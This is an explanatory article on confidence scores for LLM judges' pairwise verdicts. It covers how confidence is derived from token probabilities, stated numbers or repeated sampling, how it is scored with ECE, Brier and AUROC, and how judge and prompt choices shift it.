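# Confidence in LLM judges' pairwise verdicts and how well it tracks reliability

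## What is a judge's confidence, and what could it predict?

A large language model (LLM) can grade the work of other language models. A common method is pairwise judging, in which a developer shows a model a question and two responses and asks which response is better. This model is the judge, and its choice is the verdict. Developers combine thousands of verdicts to rank chatbots, check whether a new version beats the old one, and produce training signals, mostly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

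Suppose an LLM judge compares two responses to the question "How many days will February 2100 have?" One response is "28. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, and 400 does not divide 2100." The other is "29! Four divides 2100, so it is a leap year and February gets its extra day." Whoever sets up the comparison chooses which response goes in the prompt's first slot and which goes in the second. The judge then writes "A" if it prefers the response in the first slot, "B" if it prefers the one in the second, or "C" for a tie if the prompt allows ties. An order swap gives the same judge the same pair with the responses in exchanged slots. A judge that writes "A" both times has flipped, because it preferred a different response each time.

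### Where the practice came from

LLM judging in this form dates from 2023. That March, the developers of the chatbot Vicuna used GPT-4 to compare chatbots in a blog post. A few months later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They built two collections of human preferences to test judges against. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to them. Chatbot Arena was a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. By June 2026 the total was above 82 million, according to its successor, Arena (2026).

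The headline result was that GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons where both had picked a winner, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. (Guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them.)

The first reports of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the answer in one position, came at the same time. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, then swapped the order of the answers. The result changed on 37 of the 80 questions, and on 66 with ChatGPT as judge, although the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test, with two very similar answers from one model, and GPT-4 gave consistent results on only 65% of pairs. These numbers are now out of date.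 In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict after a swap on fewer than 2% of pairs in each of two benchmarks.

### Why attach a confidence to a verdict

A judge's confidence is a number meant to distinguish close calls from obvious choices, because a verdict of "A" alone looks the same in both cases. It can come from the probability the model gave the verdict token, a number the model states when asked, or how often repeated runs agree.

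Confidence is appealing in practice because a user can accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a stronger judge or a person. This can save a lot of money. Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6 at about $12 per thousand judgments, compared with about four cents for JEV, a commercial judge that returns label probabilities but no text.

Wang and colleagues tried an early version of this. They had GPT-4 judge each pair six times, three times in each order, and gave human annotators the 20% of pairs with the most scattered verdicts. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Giving the annotators a random 20% would have raised it to about 70%, because their majority opinion was also the answer key, so every pair they judged counted as correct. Choosing pairs by uncertainty added the last four points, or about three pairs out of 80.

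### Three things a confidence could predict

A confidence of 0.9 means little unless we know what it is the probability of. Researchers have scored judges against human labels, checkable answers, and the judges' own verdicts after swapping the order of the two responses.

**Agreement with a human label.** The label may be one person's vote or the majority of several, and the right confidence depends on which. Suppose 75% of readers prefer one response. A judge that picks it is certain to match the majority but has only a 75% chance of matching a randomly chosen reader, so its confidence should be 1 if the target is the majority and 0.75 if it is a single vote. Two random readers agree with each other only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority, which makes 85% agreement between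 judge and human, against 81% between humans, somewhat less impressive.

Single votes are noisy. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one visitor's vote. The judges' median agreement with the votes was a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). But two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, favoured the same chatbot as the voters in 22 of the 23 match-ups where the voters had a clear overall preference, so much of the disagreement on individual votes evidently averages out. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve judges all chose the same response and the voter still agreed only 60.6% of the time. With one vote per comparison, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from unusual votes and how much from a bias the judges share.

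Majority labels are steadier, but they can hide disagreement. The three annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues matched their own majority 69% to 76% of the time, and these figures are inflated because each annotator's vote counted towards the majority. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) had six people rate how well 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, described those changes. All six gave the same score on only 8.5% of the messages. When raters split like this, several scores may be defensible, so a judge that differs from the pooled label is not necessarily wrong. He and colleagues recommend holding out one rater at a time and measuring how well that person matches the pooled label of the others, which gives a fair human score to compare the judge with. Their data are ratings of single items, but the same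 reasoning applies to pairs.

**Correctness.** Some questions have answers that a program or an answer key can check, and the response people prefer may be wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers judge hard problems poorly because they tend to favour responses that look plausible or are longer. Their benchmark has 350 pairs of responses in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. To make it, they had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so their style reveals little about which is correct. GPT-4o judged these pairs barely better than chance in 2024, while Li and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-6's accuracy at 93.1%.

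Correctness has limits as a target because many requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no right answer. Answer keys also contain errors. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 26 factuality items on which two judges had both been marked wrong, and the evidence failed to support the official label on 24 of them. Still, the difference between correctness and preference matters enough that Arena (2026) now has a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by votes.

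**The same preference after an order swap.** This test is popular and easy to run because it needs no labels. It can expose errors but cannot rule them out. If a pair has one right answer and the judge flips, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that flips on 20% of such pairs cannot exceed 90% accuracy across the two orders. A judge that picks the same response in both orders may still be wrong both times. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding worked examples to the prompt, but cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

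Researchers also count flips differently. Zheng and colleagues treat a flip as a tie, as do Han and Kim. Tan and colleagues treat it as an error, though they count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. The same two outputs can therefore get different scores in different papers.

The three tests can give different results on the February pair if the one person who labelled it forgot the rule about century years and chose "29".

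| Verdict, original order | Verdict after the swap | Agrees with the label? | Correct? | Survives the swap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 28 | no | yes | yes |
| 29 | 29 | yes | no | yes |
| 28 | 29 | no | yes | no |
| 29 | 28 | yes | no | no |

(The middle two columns grade the verdict in the original order.) Something similar happens with real judges. Of the five that Han and Kim tested, Claude Opus 5.5 kept its verdict most often when the order was swapped, in 89.4% of comparisons, but its kappa with the human votes was 0.20, the second lowest. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept its verdict less often, in 85.8%, and had the highest kappa, 0.30. Even if confidence perfectly predicted whether a verdict would survive a swap, it might be a poor guide to which response a voter preferred.

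### How to score a confidence

Each measure below requires a confidence for each verdict and a record of whether that verdict was right. "Right" can refer to any of the three targets, as long as it refers to the same one throughout.

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Among the verdicts that carry a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated judge gets 80% right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

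ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. Sixty fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, and the other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, a right verdict adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so lower scores are better. Some researchers sum the squared error over every possible label, which doubles the score for a two-way choice, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

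AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right verdicts have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the only wrong one has 0.7, the right verdict has the higher confidence in two of the three comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing.

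Coverage is the share of verdicts left after the user sets aside those below a confidence threshold. It is best read alongside the accuracy or error rate of the remaining verdicts. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) try to keep that error rate below a chosen limit. If a threshold keeps 50 of 100 verdicts and 45 of those are right, accuracy is 90% at 50% coverage.

These measures can disagree badly. Here are three imaginary judges, each right on 75 of the same 100 pairs:

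| Judge | Confidence it reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.75 on every verdict | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 75%, for a random half |
| Sorted | 0.90 on 50 verdicts (45 right), 0.60 on 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 | 90% |
| Inflated | 0.99 and 0.85 on those same two groups | 0.17 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 90% |

Flat is calibrated on average and has a perfect ECE, because it always reports a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time. But its confidence scores are useless for finding the 25 bad verdicts, because all 100 verdicts have the same score and any threshold keeps all of them or none. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the same example with 0.7, and note that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by always reporting its overall accuracy.

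Inflated has the opposite problem. Its confidence is far too high, and it does worse than Flat on both ECE and the Brier score, but the half of its verdicts with higher confidence is better than the other half. The Brier score combines calibration with how well confidence separates good verdicts from bad. For every judge here, always reporting the average would give a score of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Separating good verdicts from bad lowers the score by 0.0225 for both Sorted and Inflated, but Inflated's exaggeration raises its score by 0.0353.

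Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, since a user cannot learn from a ranking how far to trust any one answer. That is fair when a person reads the confidence as a probability, but for triage AUROC seems more useful. With some labelled verdicts, a user can find that Inflated is right 90% of the time when it reports 0.99 and 60% of the time when it reports 0.85, and replace those numbers with the measured rates. This turns Inflated into Sorted, but replacing Flat's numbers cannot do the same for Flat.

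ECE also depends on the bins. A judge might report 0.90 confidence on half its verdicts and get 60% of them right, then report 0.60 on the other half and get 90% right. One wide bin gives an ECE of 0 because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, while ten narrow bins give 0.30. The AUROC is 0.30 either way, which is worse than the 0.50 the judge would get by reporting the same confidence on every verdict.

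Real judges can come close to the Flat case. Badshah and colleagues compared two confidence measures for the same verdicts by Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench pairs without ties. The verdicts matched the human preference 75.5% of the time. The judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.484, while the probability of the verdict token had an ECE of 0.185 and an AUROC of 0.741. Choosing by ECE would therefore favor the stated confidence, even though it distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

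## How is confidence computed from token probabilities or a stated number?

Token confidence is computed from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens as it writes. Stated confidence is a number the model gives only if the prompt asks for it. Sampling confidence is how often repeated runs give the same verdict.

### From scores to the probability of a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

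p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At T = 1, if the logit for "A" is 1.39 higher than the logit for "B", "A" is about four times as likely as "B", because exp(1.39) is about 4.

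Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict on the February pair, and the softmax gives 0.72 to "A", 0.18 to "B", 0.06 to "C" for a tie, and 0.04 to all other tokens combined. The simplest token confidence is the probability of the token the judge writes, so a verdict of "A" has a confidence of 0.72. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*. They had nine judges compare answers from two Llama 2 models, with "1", "2" and "Tie" as the verdict labels, and recorded the raw probability of the label each judge wrote.

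Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio between the probabilities of "A" and "B", from 4:1 to 16:1, so the same model judging the same pair gets a different confidence. Badshah and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, where a judge always writes the most likely token, but computed the probabilities from the raw logits, as at T = 1. A judge that samples its tokens at T = 1 will write "B" on 18% of runs, and the raw confidence of that verdict is 0.18. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) avoids assigning such a low confidence to the verdict by using the larger of the two label probabilities.

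Token confidence also depends on where the verdict appears in the output. In the default prompt used by Xie and colleagues, the judge gives its verdict first and then explains it. In another version, the judge explains first, so the probability of the verdict token depends on the explanation. A judge that has just argued for the first response will almost certainly write "1". Its token confidence will be high even if, on another run, it would have argued for the second response.

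Developers who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) can see every logit. Those who use a judge through a company's API get log-probabilities at best. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, here −0.33 for "A", −1.71 for "B" and −2.81 for "C", and exp(−0.33) gives back 0.72. Logarithms are convenient when a label takes more than one token. If a model writes "TIE" as "T" and then "IE", the label's probability is the probability of "T" times the probability of "IE" given "T", so the two log-probabilities add.

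### Which tokens count

The same four probabilities give different confidences, depending on what the developer does with the tie and the leftover tokens.

| Definition | Calculation | Confidence in "A" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw probability | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Renormalised over A and B | 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) | 0.80 |
| Renormalised over A, B and tie | 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18 + 0.06) | 0.75 |
| Margin of A over B | 0.72 − 0.18 | 0.54 |

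A user who accepts verdicts with confidence above 0.78 would accept this one under the second definition and reject it under the other three, so users can't simply apply one paper's threshold to another paper's definition of confidence.

Landesberg, like Badshah and colleagues, renormalises the token probabilities over "A" and "B". Landesberg divides the larger probability by the sum of the two. Badshah and colleagues apply the softmax to the "A" and "B" logits alone, which gives the same value at the same temperature. The resulting confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and is never below 0.5.

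Leaving out ties is harmless in the study by Badshah and colleagues, because its prompt and data include none. Landesberg's prompt allows ties, so the formula can mislead there. If a second pair has 0.50 on "A", 0.05 on "B" and 0.44 on the tie, the judge is almost as likely to call a tie as to pick "A", and the raw confidence is only 0.50. Renormalising over "A" and "B" raises the confidence to 0.91, well above the 0.80 for the February pair. That 0.91 is the probability of "A" given that the judge picks a winner. It can be useful, but sorting verdicts by it will put some near-ties at the top.

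Renormalising also hides how likely the judge was to write any label. If "A" has a probability of 0.0008 and "B" has 0.0002, the renormalised confidence in "A" is still 0.80. Badshah and colleagues may have had this problem. Their prompt asks for the verdict "A" or "B" in brackets, so a judge that obeys starts with a bracket, yet they describe reading the logits of "A" and "B" at the first token. Their token confidence still separated right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.741 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the two logits evidently carry information even where the judge is unlikely to write either letter. Anyone copying the method could check for this problem by recording the total probability of the labels, which is 0.96 in the February example.

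A label can also have several spellings. The 0.72 for "A" might consist of 0.60 for "A", 0.09 for the same letter with a space in front and 0.03 for "a", each a separate token. A developer who reads only the token that the judge wrote would then report 0.60. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, add the spellings up. Their judges grade students' science answers with "yes" or "no" instead of comparing two responses, but the formula carries over directly:

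token confidence = Σ p(t), over every token t among the 20 most likely that spells the judge's verdict, ignoring case

The label "A" is also an English word, so a judge that starts its reply with "A" may be about to write "A tie" rather than choose response A.

APIs return only the few most likely tokens at each step, often 20 and sometimes 5. When the judge writes its most likely token, the raw confidence is available because that token is at the top of the list. Renormalising also requires the probability of the other label, which may not be listed. If "B" is missing, its probability is at most that of the last token on the list. For example, if "A" has 0.99 and the last token listed has 0.001, the confidence renormalised over A and B is between about 0.999 and 1, which is close enough for most purposes. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study of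 how AI agents choose actions, instead excluded five GPT-4o-mini results in which "yes" or "no" was missing. Excluding five results makes little difference, but routinely excluding such results for judges would mostly remove lopsided verdicts, which users of confidence scores most want to keep.

Judges that rate a single response can also use label probabilities. G-Eval, a method from 2023, averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability, so 0.6 on a rating of 4 and 0.4 on a rating of 5 gives 4.4. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) uses G-Eval as its token-based baseline. The average is a finer score than a single rating, but it doesn't measure confidence, because 0.3 on a rating of 3 and 0.7 on a rating of 5 also gives 4.4.

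### Confidence in the verdict and confidence in the responses

Token probabilities exist for the two responses as well as for the verdict, and Xie and colleagues give the two quantities separate names. Evaluation confidence is the probability of the verdict token. Response confidence is the average probability that the model writing a response gave to the tokens in it:

response confidence = (1/n) Σ p(token t | the question and all earlier tokens)

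In one example, the task is to name a unique trait of the raccoon. One response describes the animal's masked face, and the other describes an ability to "open and close its eyes while they are closed". The judge prefers the first with an evaluation confidence of 0.89, while the response confidences are 0.88 and 0.69. The response confidences come from the models that wrote the responses, so a developer needs log-probabilities from those models as well as the judge.

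Response confidence might help a judge spot invented facts, since a model may be less sure of the tokens it makes up. To test this, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 694 human-labelled comparisons and put each response's confidence in the prompt as a phrase, such as "Highly confident" for values from 0.8 to 0.9. On 220 comparisons about the 2024 Olympics, this judge had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.621, against 0.582 for a version trained without the phrases. Four of six general-purpose judges did worse when given the same information without extra training. The fine-tuned judge's gain is small and comes from a small test set. It may also partly reflect the annotators' guidelines, which told them to consider the "confidence of each response".

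From here on, confidence means confidence in the verdict.

### Asking for a number

Researchers get a stated confidence by adding a sentence or two to the prompt, which they have worded in many different ways. Some ask the judge for a rating along with its verdict. Others ask for a probability instead of a verdict, as in *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of quick decisions in which every closed model lists a probability for each option.

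| Where | What the judge has to write | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landesberg, first version | A, B or TIE, then "rate your confidence (1-5, where 5 is very confident)" | 1 to 5 |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | yes or no, and a rating c | 1 to 10, rescaled as (c − 1) / 9 |
| Badshah and colleagues | A or B, and "a score between 0.0 (total guess) and 1.0 (absolute certainty)" | 0 to 1 |
| Hsiao | True or False, and a score under a written rubric | 0 to 100 |
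| Landesberg, second version | "What is the probability that Response A is better than Response B?" | 0 to 1 |
| *System1-Arena* | a probability for each option, adding up to 1 | 0 to 1 per option |

These numbers do not all mean the same thing. With two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right about half the time, so its probability of being right is 0.5. On the scale used by Badshah and colleagues, a total guess is 0.0. A judge that followed the instructions perfectly would report 0.0 on its guesses, get half of them right, and receive a terrible ECE for it. The (c − 1) / 9 rule has the same flaw, since it turns the lowest rating into a probability of zero. A fairer conversion for a two-way choice would be 0.5 + s/2, where s is the score on a 0-to-1 scale. (AUROC would not change, because the conversion keeps the verdicts in the same order.)

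In practice, judges seldom use the bottom of the scale. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled judges' stated and token confidences and found that 86% were above 0.8 and 0.62% were below 0.2. The flaw therefore distorts ECE less than it could, but it is still a reason not to draw close comparisons between the ECE of a stated score and that of a token probability.

A direct probability avoids the problem because it gives both the direction and the strength of the preference. If the judge answers 0.3 to Landesberg's question, the verdict is B and the confidence is 0.7, or max(p, 1 − p) in general. If the developer already has a verdict from another prompt, the two may conflict, for instance when the judge chose A earlier and now gives A a probability of 0.4. The format in *System1-Arena* can also give a tie its own probability. It assigns a probability of zero to any option the judge leaves out,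 so an incomplete answer looks like a certain one.

Hsiao adds to the usual request a warning that the judge has been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations". Hsiao also adds a short debate, in which the judge argues for "True", then for "False", before deciding. Both fit in a single call, though the debate makes the reply longer and so more expensive.

### Judging the same pair several times

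Sampling confidence works with any judge, because it needs nothing but verdicts. The developer sets the temperature above 0, runs the prompt n times and computes

sampling confidence = (number of runs with the most common verdict) / n

Confidence can be computed by calling the judge n times instead of once and taking the share of verdicts that agree with the majority. Four verdicts of "A" and one of "B" give 0.8. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used five runs, which with two labels can only give 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. In their data, 89.5% of gradings were unanimous, so they all scored 1.0 and the measure could not distinguish between them.

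If the judge writes its verdict immediately at temperature 1, repeated sampling estimates the token probability but takes more compute than reading it directly. In the February example, the share of "A" verdicts would approach 0.72 as the number of runs grows. The standard error of that share is 0.20 with five runs and 0.10 with twenty.

Token confidence and agreement across sampled verdicts can differ when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. If half of its chains of reasoning favour A, half favour B, and each ends with a probability of 0.99 for the response it favoured, token confidence is 0.99 on every run even though the verdicts split evenly. Sampling captures variation in the reasoning that a single token probability misses, which seems the best argument for running the judge several times.

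Using few runs also inflates sampling confidence, because the formula always counts the majority verdict. A judge that tossed a coin would average 0.69 with five runs and 0.59 with twenty. A similar effect may appear in the results of Xie and colleagues, who measured confidence in several ways for six judges on MT-Bench. Average sampling confidence fell from 0.81 with five runs to 0.79 with ten and 0.76 with twenty, while token confidence averaged 0.80 and stated confidence 0.77.

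Xie and colleagues conclude that the methods follow the same patterns. The average confidences are close, and Llama-2-70B is the most confident judge under every method. But GPT-4o had the lowest token confidence of the six judges, at 0.70, and the third-highest stated confidence, at 0.76. Averages also don't show whether the methods give low confidence to the same pairs, which a user would need to know before swapping one method for another.

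Some variants change the prompt between runs. Badshah and colleagues tested an earlier method called "simulated annotators", which runs the judge five times, each with its own five worked examples drawn from a pool of 50. The confidence is the share of runs that agree with the majority. Badshah and colleagues' own method uses only two calls, one for each order of the two responses, and averages the resulting probabilities.

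Landesberg shows how to reduce the number of calls when the judge scores four responses one by one and the highest score wins. Scoring each response once takes 4 calls per question and found the best response 48.4% of the time. Scoring each five times takes 20 calls and raised this to 51.4%. In a simulation, scoring every response once and rescoring the top two only when their scores were close averaged 7.7 calls and reached 51.0%. The same approach would suit pairwise judging, with the prompt run again only when the first answer looks doubtful.

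### Which judges still return log-probabilities

Token confidence has become hard to get from the strongest commercial models. Hsiao reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them for the 20 most likely tokens, o1 and GPT-5 return none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them for five tokens in some configurations.

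Sources disagree about which Google Gemini models provide log-probabilities. Hsiao's main text says that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but the supplement already lists none for Gemini 3.0 Pro, from November 2025. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' outputs, lists them as available for Gemini 2.0 "and later" in April 2026. Availability may depend on which Google service a developer uses. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that Gemini's own API did not provide log-probabilities, while Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, did.

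Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found in October that the API for GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for log-probabilities. For the GPT-5 series, an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the reason that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Users apparently can't get around this by turning reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort settings from "low" to "max" but no "none".

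| Judge | Log-probabilities? | Most tokens returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | yes | 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | no | – |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | in some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.1 Pro | no, according to Hsiao | – |
| Claude, all models | no | – |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | yes | whole vocabulary |

Open-weight models lose this advantage when another company hosts them without returning log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Of the 710 endpoints (combinations of a model and a host) that replied, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Two hosts returned them for the top five tokens, xAI for the top eight, and the rest for the top 20.

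Another option is a specialised judge such as JEV, whose label probabilities Do Rosario and Atef call "native" to distinguish them from ones that a developer reconstructs from tokens. They had neither kind for GPT-6 Astra and chose to report no confidence for it rather than a stated number, which they said estimates something different. Most users of the newest general-purpose judges will probably settle for stated or sampling confidence. Research on token confidence relies mostly on open-weight and older judges, so its results may not hold for the models that people now use most.

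## How much does confidence change with the judge and the prompt?

Xie and colleagues found that, on the same 80 questions, average token confidence was 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.91 for Llama-2-70B. With a prompt that required an explanation before the verdict, GPT-4o's average rose to 0.94. Their comparison of judges and prompts is probably the most detailed so far, but all the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

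They tested six general-purpose models and three models that other researchers had trained specifically to judge. Each judge compared answers from Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, two sizes of the same chatbot. The questions were the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench and 170 instructions from the PandaLM test set, which covers less familiar tasks. Every judge saw each pair in both orders and used greedy decoding, picking the most likely token at each step. Confidence is again the raw probability of the verdict label.

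### Differences between judges

The default prompt asks for the verdict first and a short explanation afterwards. These are the averages for the six general-purpose judges:

| Judge | Confidence, MT-Bench | Confidence, PandaLM set | Ties on MT-Bench, out of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.809 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.762 | 0.806 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.791 | 0.849 | 3.0 |
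| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.848 | 0.884 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.908 | 0.931 | 13.0 |
| Mean | 0.797 | 0.850 | 19.1 |

(Tie counts are averages over the two orders, hence the halves.)

GPT-4o's low confidence is limited evidence for Xie and colleagues' view that a stronger general model is not necessarily a more stable judge. The two Llama models are closely related, and GPT-4o called two thirds of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while a judge should be unsure about close calls. Xie and colleagues did not compare these verdicts with human labels, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-4o was too unsure or Llama-2-70B too sure.

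Every judge was more confident on the PandaLM set, by between 0.023 (Llama-2-70B) and 0.110 (GPT-4o), even though one might expect unfamiliar tasks to lower confidence. A threshold chosen on one set of questions will therefore keep a different share of verdicts on another, even with the same judge and prompt.

Confidence was lower when the judges rated one answer at a time from 0 to 9. The six judges' average confidence was 0.654 on MT-Bench, and GPT-4o's was only 0.417. Xie and colleagues suggest that an answer is harder to score without another to compare it with. That may be true, but part of the gap arises because a rating has ten possible labels and a pairwise verdict has three. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 6 and 7 has a confidence of about 0.5, even though both ratings mean that the answer is decent but not great.

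Llama-2-70B, which was judging answers from its own model family, was the most confident judge in the table. The other five judges' confidence averaged 0.775 on MT-Bench. When rating single answers, Llama-2-70B had a confidence of 0.953, against 0.594 for the other five. It also gave the Llama-2-7B answers a higher average score, 7.9 out of 9 against 6.2. Xie and colleagues speculate that shared training data and a familiar style make a judge more generous and more confident.

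The evidence for this is thin. Self-preference could explain the high ratings, but in the pairwise test both answers came from Llama 2 models, so a preference for the family's style wouldn't favor either one. Llama-2-70B might also be confident about everything. Xie and colleagues had the judges compare answers from four other model families on a separate set of questions about the 2024 Olympics, and Llama-2-70B's confidence was 0.973, against 0.968 to 0.986 for the other five judges. However, that prompt asked for reasoning first, which pushes all judges' confidence towards 1 and could hide a difference. A fair test would have judges from several families judge each other's answers and give the verdict before any reasoning.

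### Asking for reasoning first

Xie and colleagues tried two other prompts on the same pairs. In one, they asked the judge for a short explanation before the verdict instead of after it. In the other, they asked the judge to write its own brief answer to the question as a reference before giving its verdict.

| Judge | Reasoning first, MT-Bench | Reasoning first, PandaLM set | Own answer first, MT-Bench | Own answer first, PandaLM set |
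| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.966 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.944 | 0.947 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.924 | 0.962 | 0.802 | 0.809 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| Mean | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.881 | 0.882 |

Moving the explanation before the verdict raised mean confidence on MT-Bench from 0.797 to 0.972, a bigger change than switching from one judge to almost any other. It also changed the judges' ranking by confidence, with GPT-3.5 Turbo falling from second to last and Llama-3-70B rising from third to first.

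The three specially trained judges follow the same pattern. On MT-Bench, pairwise confidence was 0.990 for Prometheus2-7B, 0.967 for the larger Prometheus2-8x7B, and about 0.60 for PandaLM-7B. The Prometheus models were trained to write their reasoning before the verdict, while PandaLM was trained to write the verdict first. General-purpose judges have about the same confidence as Prometheus when they also reason first, so the gap probably comes from this order rather than from Prometheus being more decisive.

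Reasoning first also changed the verdicts. GPT-4o's ties on MT-Bench fell from 53.5 to 13, so much of its new confidence is in verdicts it had not given before. (In Xie and colleagues' full results, reasoning reduced ties in every experiment except Llama-3-70B on MT-Bench, where ties rose from 3 to 4.5, though they write that it reduced ties in all of them.) When GPT-4o picked a winner, it chose the 13B model 62% of the time with the verdict first and 63% with the reasoning first. The extra decisions therefore lean the same way overall, though that doesn't show that they were right.

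The likely reason for the jump is that the explanation usually names a winner, and the verdict token then repeats it. If r stands for a piece of reasoning that the judge might write, the chance that a fresh run ends in "A" is

P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(A | r)

Token confidence after reasoning is only the probability of the verdict given the one piece of reasoning that the judge happened to write. Suppose that 72% of the reasoning a judge might write about the February pair favours "28", the rest favours "29", and the verdict follows the reasoning with a probability of 0.99. A fresh run then picks "28" with probability 0.72 × 0.99 + 0.28 × 0.01 = 0.716. But on every run, the token confidence in the answer that the reasoning favours is 0.99, even when that answer is "29".

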